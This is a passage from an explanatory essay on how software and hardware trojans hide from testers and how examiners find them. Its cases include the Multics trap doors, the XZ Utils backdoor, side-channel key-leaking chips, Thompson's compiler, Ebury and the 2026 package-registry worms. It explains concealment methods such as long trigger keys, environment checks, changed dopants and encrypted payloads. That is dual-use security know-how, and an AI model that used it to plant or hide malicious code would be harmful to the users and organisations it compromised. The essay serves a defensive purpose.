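A long key keeps the trojan from being triggered by accident, but the trojan's owner must have some way to deliver it. An owner who can't reach the component after planting the trojan has to rely on something that happens by itself, such as a date or a number of startups, and these triggers are the easiest for a tester to try in full.

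### The Multics trap doors

Two well-documented cases illustrate these considerations. Both concern access rather than leaked secrets, but a trigger works the same way whatever the payload does.

Multics was an operating system that let many people share one computer. The US Air Force wanted to know whether users with Secret and Top Secret clearances could safely share a Multics computer at the Pentagon. Karger and Schell, then Air Force officers, planted their first trap door in the copy of Multics that ran at MIT. They altered a routine that normally received three pieces of data from the program calling it, so that it also checked the 72 bits in memory just after the third. If those bits matched a key, the routine let the calling program read or change any word of the operating system's memory. Otherwise it finished as usual.

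Ordinary programs supplied no key, so each call compared the trap door's key with whatever data happened to be where the caller's key would go. Thousands of users were unknowingly testing the trap door, and Karger and Schell made its key long so that none of them would trigger it. A billion tries a second for a year would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of matching a 72-bit key.

Other checks also missed the trap door. It was in the compiled code, so the source code didn't show it. MIT regularly checked the dates on its system files for signs of tampering, but Karger and Schell had restored the altered file's old date. They estimated the whole job at 18 hours' work and $80 of computer time. In the spring of 1973 they told Honeywell, the manufacturer, which recompiled the routine so that the trap door would not reach other customers.

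They put a second trap door, which was harmless, into the MIT development system for Honeywell's next model, and it reached the Pentagon. Changing one instruction would have activated it. They hinted at it in their June 1974 report, with a single sentence stating that a change that could have included a trap door had gone from MIT to every installation of the new model.

Nobody found the trap door for about another year. Then, during an intensive security audit at General Motors, which also used Multics, the altered routine returned an error that made no sense. The auditors found the trap door because the routine behaved slightly wrongly in ordinary use, not because they guessed a key. Karger and Schell don't mention a key for this trap door. We can't tell from this case how long a finished trap door would have lasted, because a real adversary would have had good reason to fix the error.

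For several years afterwards, people contacted Karger and Schell whenever the MIT system crashed without explanation, in case a forgotten trap door was to blame. The two say they left none behind, but no test could have confirmed this.

In 2002 they concluded that quality testing and authorised hacking are "utterly useless" for detecting malicious software whose trigger is a key unknown to the testers. As evidence they cited "Easter eggs", jokes that programmers hide in commercial products, usually without permission, and that appear only after an unlikely combination of inputs. Many of these got through the manufacturers' tests, although any that testers caught would never have become known. The conclusion is too strong for the kind of backdoor that ROSA found, because the fuzzer can work out the key from the program itself. It holds for the XZ Utils backdoor, which Kokkonis and colleagues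 left out of their collection because triggering it would have meant breaking the cryptography.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, someone with the authority to publish new versions put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor targeted the SSH server, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. The standard SSH server doesn't use XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified their versions so that they loaded the XZ library.

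Part of the xz backdoor was only in the packaged releases, so anyone who read the public repository missed it. The rest was in files that looked like test data. The packaged part added the hidden code only during package builds for certain Linux distributions on one common type of processor. Once installed, the code checked that it was running inside the SSH server, that nobody had started the server from an ordinary terminal and that certain debugging settings were off. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, interpreted several of these conditions as obstacles for investigators.

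If the conditions held, the code inserted itself into the step that checks a user's login key. Patrakov (2024), in *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, reposted a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The backdoor ran a command on the server only if the command came with a valid signature from one private key. The signature also covered the server's identity, so nobody could record a command sent to one server and use it on another. If the signature was wrong, the login continued normally. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to detect infected servers over the network unless the backdoor had a bug. Examiners could still inspect the installed file, and Freund's message included a script for that.

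Freund found the backdoor without triggering it. Over several weeks he had noticed that SSH logins on his test systems used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A login attempt for a nonexistent user failed, but it took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay came from the hidden code's preparations, mainly a slow search through the program's tables of function names. The code did this before any message from its owner could arrive. On an older machine, asking the server for its help text took about 0.5 seconds under the conditions that the code required. When Freund changed one setting so that those conditions were no longer met, it took 0.01 seconds.

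Valsorda thought the discovery was down to chance, and he seems mostly right. Freund, who describes himself as "*not* a security researcher", happened to investigate a half-second slowdown. But the discovery was also possible because the trojan was never fully dormant. Although no test could reach its payload, its environment checks and preparations ran every time the server started and took a measurable amount of time. Freund reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024, when the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

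### Whether a trojan has to be dormant

Some trojans are never dormant. Crypto AG's machines had no trigger and encrypted every message weakly, and some tampered chips constantly leak a key through variations in power use smaller than the ordinary electrical noise.

An always-on trojan is active from the first test. Testers miss it, usually because the test measures something else. For example, a Crypto AG customer who encrypted a message and decrypted it to get the original text back had run the weakened cipher twice without testing its strength.

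Calling a trojan that leaks constantly "dormant" because the tester's instruments miss it would hide a practical difference. To find a trojan that waits for a trigger, the examiner needs more varied inputs or a way to read the component without running it. More varied inputs don't help with a leak that is always on, so the examiner needs to measure something new, such as the files that a program writes during a login. XZ Utils required both approaches. No input that Freund could have sent would have triggered the payload, but timing measurements exposed the preparations for it.

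Dormancy is a common way to hide, but a secret-leaking trojan doesn't have to be dormant. All of these trojans let the system pass the checks a normal user would run. The typewriters still typed, Crypto AG's machines decrypted what they had encrypted, Multics kept serving its users, and Freund's infected server correctly rejected a user who didn't exist.

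## Checking chips that handle cryptographic keys

To check an encryption chip, a buyer can give it a known key and message and compare the ciphertext with what the cipher's published definition requires. A chip that passes for many messages almost certainly encrypts correctly, but a trojan in it can still leak the key through a side channel, such as the chip's power use, without changing the ciphertext. A trojan in a chip that isn't built for encryption, such as a computer's main processor, can also steal secrets that pass through it.

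### A processor that steals passwords

In 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* how little circuitry the second kind needs. They edited the design of the Leon3, a processor whose plans are public. Their main modification added 1,341 logic gates to about 1.79 million, an increase of 0.08%, and 117 lines to a design description of 11,195. It gave the processor a hidden mode that ran instructions the operating system could not see. The instructions arrived in a network packet. The operating system triggered the trojan by reading the packet, which it had to do before it could decide to discard it.

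One hidden program waited for software that displayed "Password:" and recorded what the user typed next. It then sent the passwords over the network, in one version by overwriting packets the computer was already sending. The researchers tested this program in a simulator and a simpler one, a backdoor that accepted a fixed password for any account, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after buying it. By their account, an earlier trojan from IBM needed only 406 gates but could leak only one kind of key, while theirs could run any program the attacker sent.

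The hidden mode's one side effect was to take over part of the processor's fast memory, which left less for other programs. Test programs ran 13% slower on average when the backdoor was always active. They ran 1.34% slower when it was active only for a single break-in, compared with 1.32% when an intruder logged in with the real password and copied the same file. A backdoor that steals passwords has to stay active, so an examiner has a better chance of noticing it, but only if they know how fast a clean processor would run.

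### Reading a key out of the noise

Lin, Kasper and colleagues (2009), in *Trojan Side Channels*, designed trojans that leak an encryption key through tiny changes in a chip's power use, rather than in network packets, where a monitor could find it. The simplest version would switch a few extra circuits whenever a key bit is 1, but then anyone who measured the chip's power could read the key. So they first combined each key bit with a pseudorandom sequence, which looks random although a small circuit generates it from a fixed starting point. The sequence flips the bit in some clock cycles and leaves it alone in others. Only the trojan's owner, who knows the sequence, can undo the flips and read the key.

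The changes can be much smaller than the chip's ordinary electrical noise. Suppose that the trojan adds one unit to the power or subtracts one, while the noise has a standard deviation of 100 units. A single measurement is then useless. Averaging *N* measurements reduces the noise to 100/√*N*, but a signal that always points the same way keeps its full size. It stands out at three standard deviations when

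1 = 3 × 100/√*N*, so *N* = 300² = 90,000

The owner reverses the sign of every measurement in which the sequence flipped the bit, so that the signal has the same sign in all of them. An examiner who doesn't know the sequence averages roughly equal numbers of +1 and −1, so the result is near zero however many measurements there are.

| Signal as a share of the noise | Measurements the owner needs | Time at 1,000 measurements a second |
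|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 900 | 1 second |
| 1/100 | 90,000 | 90 seconds |
| 1/1,000 | 9 million | 2.5 hours |
| 1/10,000 | 900 million | 10 days |

At three standard deviations, the owner would misread about one bit in 740. They would read a 128-bit key without error about 84% of the time, and could usually correct a mistake by trying to flip the bits they were least sure of.

An examiner could also try to guess the sequence. The generator in Lin and colleagues' design held 20 bits, so an examiner who knew its wiring would have about a million starting values to try. A threshold of three standard deviations would be too low, because noise alone would push about 2,700 of the million wrong guesses past it. A threshold of six would remove nearly all the false matches and take 360,000 measurements. Learning the wiring is the hard part, since an examiner who knew it would already have found the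 trojan.

In a second design, the researchers used bits of the message being encrypted in place of a generator. The owner's secret was which message bits the trojan used, and in what order. There are about 2⁵⁵ possibilities with eight bits and about 2¹¹⁰ with 16. The researchers built this design on an FPGA and could pick out the correct key value from 20,000 power traces, each a recording of the chip's power use while it encrypts.

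Wireless chips can also leak keys through their radio signals. No transmitter meets its specification exactly, so the rules allow the signal to vary a little. Jin and Makris hid the key in variations within this allowance, and later had such chips manufactured with Liu. According to *On Trojan Side Channel Design and Identification*, a 2014 paper on detection by Zhang, Su and colleagues, the chips leaked their keys and passed the conventional tests. Liu, Jin and Makris could still tell them from clean chips by comparing side-channel measurements, but they had clean chips for the comparison because they had made both kinds.

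### Trojans that add no gates

All the trojans so far add circuits, which an examiner might see. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes two that do not. Manufacturers make transistors by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. There are two types, and a transistor with the wrong type in the wrong place can stay on or off permanently, while the chip's wires and outlines look exactly as they should. Some companies already change dopants to stop competitors from copying their chips, so the technique is practical.

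The first trojan weakened a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Chips use such generators to create keys, so an adversary who can predict the output can learn new keys without the chip transmitting anything. The original generator produces each 128-bit number by encrypting one secret value with another, and both values change. The trojan fixed the second value and all but *n* bits of the first. With *n* = 32, only 4.3 billion outputs are possible. An adversary who knows the constants could try every output in about four seconds at a billion per second.

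The output still looks random because encryption thoroughly scrambles even very similar inputs. The 32-bit version passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers and the self-test that the generator runs whenever it is switched on. That self-test always uses the same input and checks only a 32-bit summary of the result, so anyone who alters the chip knows in advance what the test will check.

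A different test, looking for repeated outputs, would expose the 32-bit version. That version has only 4.3 billion possible outputs, so the chance that two match reaches one half after about 77,000 outputs, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁹ for a sound 128-bit generator. An examiner could therefore collect a few hundred thousand numbers and check them for repeats in seconds. With 64 free bits, the test needs about five billion outputs, or some 80 gigabytes, which is still feasible. The test soon becomes impractical with more free bits, but the adversary's guessing is already impractical at 64.

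The second trojan changed only two gates in a circuit that resists power analysis. The gates kept producing the right outputs but drew more current for one particular input. In simulated measurements, the trojan's owner could identify the correct key almost perfectly. The researchers found that the most common power attacks worked no better on this circuit than on the clean one. They did not test this trojan in a manufactured chip, where noise would have made the owner's task harder.

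Ender, Ghandali and colleagues (2017), in *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan*, used another method that avoids adding gates. Many encryption chips split each secret value into random shares so that power use does not depend on the value. This works only if the shares are evenly distributed. The researchers lengthened the paths of a few signals that keep the distribution even. The signals still arrive in time at normal clock speed, but at a certain higher speed they arrive too late, the shares become biased, and the chip's power use leaks information about the key. The ciphertext stays correct because the late signal affects two shares equally and the errors cancel out. The researchers demonstrated this on an FPGA, where they only had to change the routing of signals.

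### Trojans in manufactured chips

An FPGA or a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of manufacturing. Some of the same researchers later put the clock-speed trojan into two real chips. The encryption circuit was so fast that the chips' inputs could not carry a clock signal quick enough to trigger the trojan, so Ghandali and colleagues added delay gates to slow the circuit down. They could then no longer claim that the trojan added nothing, because the gates increased the circuit's area by 0.36% in the chip with 65-nanometre features and 0.37% in the 90-nanometre chip.

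With the trojan dormant, the researchers found no leak in 80 million power traces from the 65 nm chip or 50 million from the 90 nm chip. When they raised the clock speed, a leak appeared in both. They recovered a four-bit piece of the key from 40 million traces of the first chip and 25 million of the second. Recovering the rest of the key would presumably require repeating the procedure for each piece. The trojan's owner needs physical access to the chip, control of its clock and enough time to collect tens of millions of traces.

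An examiner can also look for the Trojan by varying the clock speed. The 65 nm chip worked correctly up to 33 MHz, made errors between 33 and 38 MHz, and then worked correctly again up to about 1 GHz. A tester who raises the speed until the first error and records that as the chip's limit will never reach the speeds at which it leaks. Testing at higher speeds will show the chip working correctly again, which would not be expected of an ordinary chip. The researchers recommend that chips monitor their own clock and supply voltage, since lowering the voltage has the same effect as raising the speed.

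*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2022) is the most thorough demonstration in silicon. The researchers designed a 65 nm chip with four encryption cores, two for the AES cipher and two for a smaller one called PRESENT. They then acted as a dishonest foundry employee who has only the customer's finished layout, and added a trojan to each core. They used a standard feature of chip-design software that lets engineers make late corrections without starting again. The computer work took 1 hour and 11 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the original layout. This excludes the time an outsider would need to find the key in an unfamiliar design, which they could not estimate.

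The trojan runs when a core has finished encrypting and is idle. It leaks the key two bits at a time, so a 128-bit key takes 64 steps. At each step, the two bits set a small oscillator to one of four speeds, and higher speeds draw more current. The collector can read the current levels on a sensitive ammeter without averaging. In tests that read out the first eight bits of a key, all four cores leaked on all 25 sample chips. The trojan in the faster AES core worked least well. Its parts had to go wherever there was space in a crowded layout, and its current levels were about 60 microamperes apart instead of the planned 200.

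Perez and Pagliarini's trojan leaks quickly, but an examiner who measured the right few moments would see the same steps as the attacker. The design relies on nobody checking. Lin and colleagues' design protects the leak with a secret sequence, but reading it takes tens of thousands of measurements.

### Functional tests and unused logic

Functional testing needs only the chip and a list of correct answers. It catches any trojan that changes an output the tests check, but misses those that change no output, including every power-leaking design above. The trojaned processor does change what the machine does, but only after a particular packet arrives. King and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor has at least 2⁶⁵⁵'⁸⁷² internal states, so testers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

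In the second method, the examiner searches the design for the trigger instead of trying to activate it. The examiner runs the tests on a simulated copy of the circuit and lists the parts that the tests never activated. The list should include a dormant trojan, such as the hidden mode in the Leon3, but it will also include error handling and seldom-used features, so somebody has to review it. Becker and colleagues describe a proposal by Hicks and colleagues to replace the unexercised parts of a design with software, which would remove the need to decide which of them are malicious.

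This method requires the chip's design description, which a company has for its own chips but a buyer usually doesn't. It can only find trojans that are in that description, so it misses any added by altering the layout at the foundry. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also misses trojans that are always on, because these have no rare trigger and their circuits are active in every test.

### Comparing power use with a clean chip

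An added circuit draws some current even when it is idle. In power fingerprinting, an examiner compares the power a suspect chip uses on a set of inputs with the power a clean reference chip uses on the same inputs. The method can find a trojan without triggering it.

These comparisons are limited mainly by the trojan's size. According to Becker and colleagues, they can typically find a trojan only if it makes up at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the whole design. King and colleagues' modification was about one part in 1,300 of a small processor, which is near the limit of detection. In a processor with a billion gates, the same modification would be one part in 750,000.

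Ordinary variation between chips causes this limit, since even clean chips from the same factory differ in power use. Perez and Pagliarini's faster AES core used an average of 744 microwatts when idle across the 25 samples, with a spread of about 108 microwatts in either direction. In their simulations, its trojan added about 4 microwatts of idle power. An examiner comparing one suspect chip with one clean chip could not tell so small an increase from normal variation. The trojan is much easier to find when it is active, because the current changes in a regular pattern after each encryption.

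Getting a clean reference is the harder problem. The inspectors of the Moscow typewriters had clean machines to compare with, but a chip buyer who suspects the foundry has only the foundry's chips. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip in the batch contains the trojan, and comparing them with each other does not reveal it. A computer simulation could serve as the reference, but Becker and colleagues say simulations are often not accurate enough. The usual proposal is to take a few chips apart, confirm that they match the layout, and treat the rest of the batch as clean references. This works only if the examiner can recognise a clean chip after taking it apart, which the changed dopants make difficult.

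### Looking for the leak without a reference

An examiner can avoid the problem by testing whether power use depends on the key, which does not require a second chip. Lin and colleagues outline such a test for their own trojan. The examiner records the chip's power use many times with one key, changes a single bit of the key, repeats the recordings and subtracts one average from the other. If the trojan's sequence starts from the same point each time, it doesn't cancel out and appears in the difference.

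In the noise example, the examiner needs only 90,000 recordings, the same number as the owner. Changing the key bit shifts the power by two units at every point in the sequence, and this difference reaches three standard deviations after 45,000 recordings with each value of the bit. The examiner can choose the key, which the owner can't, and this fully makes up for not knowing the owner's secret.

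The simple version fails if the trojan mixes several key bits before leaking them, because changing one bit no longer has a consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues designed a test for that case. The examiner encrypts the same message under many different keys and groups the power recordings by the values of a chosen set of key bits. The other key bits vary freely, so the cipher's own power use averages out. If the set includes all the bits that some part of the trojan mixes together, any two groups have at least an even chance of showing a lasting difference. Comparing ten pairs of groups gives about a 99.9% chance of finding one.

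The examiner doesn't know which bits the trojan mixes, but a large set is likely to include them. Zhang and colleagues suggest 80 of the 128. If the trojan mixes the key bits in fours, making 32 groups, a random choice of 80 bits has about a 15% chance of containing any particular group and a better than 99% chance of containing at least one.

In tests on an FPGA, the method found both a trojan that leaked single key bits and one that leaked them in pairs. It needed 15,231 traces when 16 storage cells switched to produce the leak, but only 1,864 when 1,024 cells did. An adversary who makes the leak stronger to collect the key sooner therefore also makes it easier to find.

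A buyer may not be able to meet the test's conditions. The examiner has to be able to set the key, and many chips are built so that nobody can change or read it after manufacture. Each recording has to start with the trojan in the same state. Most importantly, the trojan has to be leaking during the test. The paper describing the method acknowledges that it may fail on trojans with triggers and suggests combining it with a search for trigger circuits. That combination would not detect the trojan in Ghandali and colleagues' chips at normal speed, since 80 million traces showed no leak and there is no trigger circuit to find. It would be better to repeat the power measurements at several clock speeds and voltages, including some outside the chip's rated range.

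### Imaging the chip

Imaging is the most direct method. The examiner opens the package, removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the photographs with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. Imaging also works on dormant trojans, and it doesn't require a clean chip for comparison.

Photographs of the silicon reliably show extra transistors and wires. Perez and Pagliarini expect that imaging would find their trojan because of its size and the number of wires it needed, but they add that the industry does not routinely inspect chips this way. Ghandali and colleagues' delay gates should also be visible, although there are few of them. A trojan in an FPGA alters the configuration data that the user loads, so the examiner has to inspect that file rather than the silicon.

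The inspection destroys the chip, so the examiner can only check a sample. King and colleagues quote up to $250,000 and up to a week per chip. Those figures come from a magazine article published in 2000 and describe recovering a complete circuit diagram, which is more work than comparing photographs with a known layout. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip has the trojan and one sample is enough. If someone slipped tampered chips into the shipments afterwards, sampling is much less likely to find one. If 1% of the chips have a trojan, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including one, and a 90% chance takes 230. Even at a tenth of the quoted price, inspecting 230 chips would cost almost $6 million.

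The main weakness of inspecting chips by imaging is that it can miss changed dopants. Becker and colleagues reported that standard imaging shows metal wires and transistor outlines but usually not the type of dopant, particularly in chips with small features. They said a dedicated setup might identify the dopant type, but thought that doing so for millions of transistors was impractical in 2013. Without that step, an examiner can photograph a tampered chip, find that it matches the layout and declare it a clean reference. Every power comparison with that chip would then be worthless, and the examiner would have no reason to suspect a problem.

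Some designers try to stop the foundry from adding anything. One way is to have one factory make the transistors and another the wiring, so that the first doesn't know what connects to what. Perez and Pagliarini consider this a powerful defence but say it is not yet practical for mass production. Another way is to fill the empty space on the chip with dummy circuits. Perez and Pagliarini fitted their own trojans into layouts that were already about 70 to 75% full, and they estimate that a designer would have to fill more than 95% of the layout to keep such a trojan out. Neither defence helps against changed dopants, which take up no space and need no new wires.

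### Tampered building blocks

Chip designers rarely draw individual transistors. They use a library of standard cells, which are ready-made circuits for simple functions such as combining two bits, and the library often comes from the foundry or another supplier. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, July 2026) describes trojans inside the cells themselves, so the netlist is identical to that of a clean chip.

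They put such trojans into four designs, ranging from a communication circuit with 1,990 gates to an AES core with about 161,000. They tried to detect them with up to 100,000 random tests, two techniques that aim tests at rare conditions, two machine-learning classifiers, and a formal comparison with the clean netlist. None of these methods found any of the trojans. Ten tampered cells increased the AES core's area by 0.03% and its power use by 0.02%.

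The trojans' success in evading every check is less alarming than it sounds, because the classifiers and the formal comparison examine the netlist, which the trojans do not change. The researchers did not try imaging or power measurements. Their trojans also corrupt the chip's output instead of leaking a key, so the result does not show that a key-leaking trojan would fit in the same space. It does show that checking the netlist is not enough to rule out trojans in the cells.

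Imaging may not close this gap, because if the supplier tampered with the library before the designer used it, the layout contains the trojan too and the photographs will match. The examiner has to check the library directly. This is much less work than checking a whole chip, because a design may use the same few hundred cells millions of times, and each cell has a simple function that the examiner can compare with its transistors. A cell that should only combine two bits needs no memory, so any storage inside it is suspicious. The trojan in the researchers' design needs storage because it waits for a sequence of events and has to keep a record of those that have already occurred.

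## Checking software that handles passwords and keys

Software is easier to examine than a chip because anyone can copy a program, run it on a spare machine and read its code without destroying it. The login program is the classic place to steal passwords. A login program without a Trojan sends the typed password only to the hash function, so any line that also sends it to a file or a network connection needs an explanation.

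This kind of review assumes that the examiner is reading the code the program was built from. Ken Thompson's altered compiler shows how that assumption can fail.

### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained the trick in three stages. The first is that a program can print its own complete source code, along with any extra text its author adds.

The second concerns compilers written in the language they compile. C programmers write "\n" for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source has a line that amounts to "for \n, produce \n", which never gives the character's number. This works because the compiled compiler already contains the number. To add a new symbol, "\v" for a vertical tab, a programmer writes its number, 11, into the source and compiles once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v". Every later compiler will contain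 the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

The third stage combines the two. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler's source, one for his secret login password and one that reinserted both pieces. He compiled the source once and then deleted both pieces from it. Like the number 11, they survived only in the compiled compiler, which could reinsert them because they carried their own text, as the self-printing program does.

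An examiner would therefore find nothing wrong in the compiler's source code or in the login program's, which Thompson never changed. Recompiling both programs from this clean code wouldn't help, because the examiner would have to use the tampered compiler, which would insert the additions again. The same method could make a login program copy every password.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell say it was their 1974 report on Multics. They had suggested that customers recompile the system from source to remove trap doors in the compiled code, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for this purpose. The report also warned that this could fail if the intruder had changed the source, or if the compiler inserted a trap door and preserved it by recognising when it was compiling itself. Karger and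 Schell sent Thompson a new copy after his lecture, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He was right that reading source code can't expose this trojan, but a small side effect may have led to the removal of his own, just as one gave away the trojan in XZ Utils. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi that relies on forum posts, reports that he used the trojan inside his organisation, where someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. By this account, colleagues debugged the compiler and rebuilt it from assembly code, which removed the trojan without their knowing it was there.

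### Rebuilding a program and its compiler

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't, because the tools record details such as the compilation time or folder name. Once developers remove these differences, several people who don't trust each other can compile the source separately and compare the results with the published program. A mismatch means that someone tampered with the release or with one of the machines, or that the developers overlooked a harmless difference.

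This check would suit a case like SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. In 2020 intruders on its build server swapped one source file just long enough for the compiler to read it. The stored source stayed clean, and the company signed the tampered program and sent it out as an update. A build of the stored source on an independent machine would not have matched that update. But the check fails if the source itself is bad or everyone uses the same tampered compiler, because every rebuild then produces the same bad program.

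David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a remedy for the compiler problem, which he called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose an examiner has a suspect compiler, A, which its makers built by compiling its source, S, with an earlier copy of itself. The examiner also needs a second compiler, T, from different developers.

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its bytes will differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way. But X should behave as S describes, and so should A if it is honest.
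2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A. Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same source, so an honest A will match Y bit for bit.

If A contains Thompson's additions, the comparison exposes them, because neither X nor Y contains them. The additions are not in S, and T has no code to insert them. T can have faults or even trojans of its own, as long as it doesn't insert the same additions when it compiles S.

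Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the most widely used free C compiler, and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which failed the comparison as it should. The method needs a reproducible build and a second compiler that can compile S, and a newer language may not have one. It also shows only that A matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. The method is more practical than these limits suggest, because a compiler is one program and a successful check is useful to everyone who relies on that version.

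### Ebury

Software examiners are more likely to meet malware like Ebury, which steals login credentials from Linux servers, than a trojaned compiler. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Ebury* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, Ebury was first seen in 2009. Its operators mostly install it by changing shared libraries, which are files of common code that a program loads when it starts. The genuine OpenSSH program then runs the altered code and still lets administrators log in. An examiner who compared only the OpenSSH program with a clean reference would find no difference.

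The Slovak security company ESET exposed the operation in 2014, when it involved about 25,000 systems. According to SecurityWeek's *400,000 Linux Servers Hit by Ebury Botnet*, the operation continued after an attempted takedown and the sentencing of one participant, Maxim Senakh. In 2024 ESET reported that Ebury had compromised about 400,000 servers since 2009 and that more than 100,000 were still compromised in late 2023. The gang often broke into hosting companies and infected all the servers those companies rented out. As an experiment, ESET rented a server from one such company, and Ebury infected it within seven days.

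Security-conscious organizations were not necessarily safer. ESET's *Ebury botnet alive & growing; 400k Linux servers compromised* reports that the victims included kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code.

Ebury also hides from administrators with a rootkit, a tool that alters what other programs report. While active, the rootkit conceals Ebury's process, file, network socket and memory, so an administrator can't rely on an infected server's list of its files. It is safer to shut the server down, attach its disk to a clean machine and compare every library with the copy that the Linux distribution published. ESET runs decoy servers to attract attackers, but Ebury's operators recognised one, left a message saying so and abandoned it.

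ESET's 2024 account of Ebury owed much to a police investigation. In 2021 the Dutch high-tech crime unit found Ebury on the server of someone whose cryptocurrency had been stolen, and contacted ESET. If the gang had only read correspondence, the victim might never have had a reason to call the police.

### The package campaigns of 2026

Developers build modern programs largely from packages they download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Most malicious packages are new ones with misleading names. In April, PyPI (2026) described attackers who instead inject malware into widely used packages. They break into a project or steal the tokens that let a developer's computer publish new versions. Attackers can therefore use tokens stolen by one trojan to publish the next.

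The largest such campaign of the summer, known as ChainDrop, began on 4 August. Datadog Security Labs (2026) dates the first malicious commit, a change to the stored source of the storage library keyv, to 09:02 UTC. Keyv had over 600 million downloads the month before. The malicious code ran as soon as someone began to install the package. It searched the computer for passwords, keys and tokens, and if it found a suitable npm token, it added itself to every package that the victim could publish. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, notes that the altered packages kept their legitimate functions.

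Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions poisoned in under four hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the number of versions at over 1,300 and the packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. The download figure is a poor guide to the number of victims because it covers all versions, and the malicious keyv was 6.0.0, the first of a new series. Projects that depend on an older series don't normally move to a new one automatically.

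ChainDrop encrypted the data it stole so that only the attacker could read it. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) explains that it encrypted the data with a random key and then encrypted that key with the attacker's public key, which made the matching private key necessary for decryption. If the malware couldn't reach the attacker's server, it used the victim's own account to post the encrypted data in a public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Victims could download this data but not read it. They therefore could not check which secrets had been stolen and had to replace every one that the computer held. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the operators could also arm a switch that reacted when the victim cancelled a stolen token. It is therefore safer to disconnect an infected machine before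 cancelling anything.

A quieter campaign, which came to light on 2 December, used small working utilities on PyPI, including a mail parser. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports that the harmful code was encrypted, and that the key was the name of a module that normally loads with "requests", a widely used Python library. A scanner that tested the mail parser alone had not loaded that module, so the code stayed encrypted. In a developer's real project the module was often present, so the code could be decrypted. The attacker had also split the code between two packages from different accounts, so neither looked complete on its own.

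This lock is much weaker than the signature check in XZ Utils because the names of Python modules are public. An examiner who had found the decryption routine could try every module name in the common libraries within seconds. Island, the company that discovered the campaign, recommends testing packages with common libraries already loaded. The purpose of the packages is less clear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*, the latest payload was a harmless placeholder, although an earlier one gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The malware also added a startup file that remained after the developer removed the package, and the attacker could later have used it to reach passwords and cloud keys.

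In January another attacker had hidden a payload in the Basque dictionary of a fake spellchecker. The first three versions contained the payload but no code to run it, and the next version added that code, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). A reviewer who approved an early version and then accepted updates automatically would have installed a working trojan.

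### How long the trojans lasted

| Trojan | Reach | Time until someone caught it |
|---|---|---|
| ChainDrop | 444 packages | Under an hour |
| Altered Claude Code extension | At most 5,000 users | About 11 hours |
| Locked Python packages | At most a few hundred downloads each | 68 days |
| SolarWinds | Fewer than 18,000 customers | About nine months |
| Ebury | About 25,000 systems when exposed | About five years |

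The ChainDrop figure comes from Elastic's monitoring tool, which raised an alert at 5:39 a.m. If that was New York time, the alert came 37 minutes after the first malicious commit. The extension was a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that attackers had altered on Cursor's marketplace in October. They added 66 lines before the genuine code, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

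How long a trojan lasts seems to depend more on whether somebody is watching the place where it appears than on how many victims it has. Ebury had more victims than the extension and lasted thousands of times longer. Security companies scan new npm releases within minutes, and ChainDrop republished itself there hundreds of times. Nobody routinely scans the libraries on a hosting company's rented servers.

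The SolarWinds intruders were also selective. Thousands of customers installed the update, but the White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The trojan did very little to the other customers. It was discovered only when FireEye, a security company among the chosen victims, investigated its own break-in.

Elastic advises developers to wait a while before adopting new versions, so that others can find the problems first. Waiting a week would have avoided ChainDrop and the altered extension, but not SolarWinds or the locked Python packages. Waiting can't help against a trojan built for a single customer, because nobody else receives a copy. The table includes only trojans that somebody caught, so it probably understates how long well-hidden ones last.

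### What each check would have found

Signed provenance is a newer check. The service that builds a package attaches a signed statement of its source repository and build process. If someone uses a stolen token to publish a package without going through the project's build service, that package should lack a valid statement.

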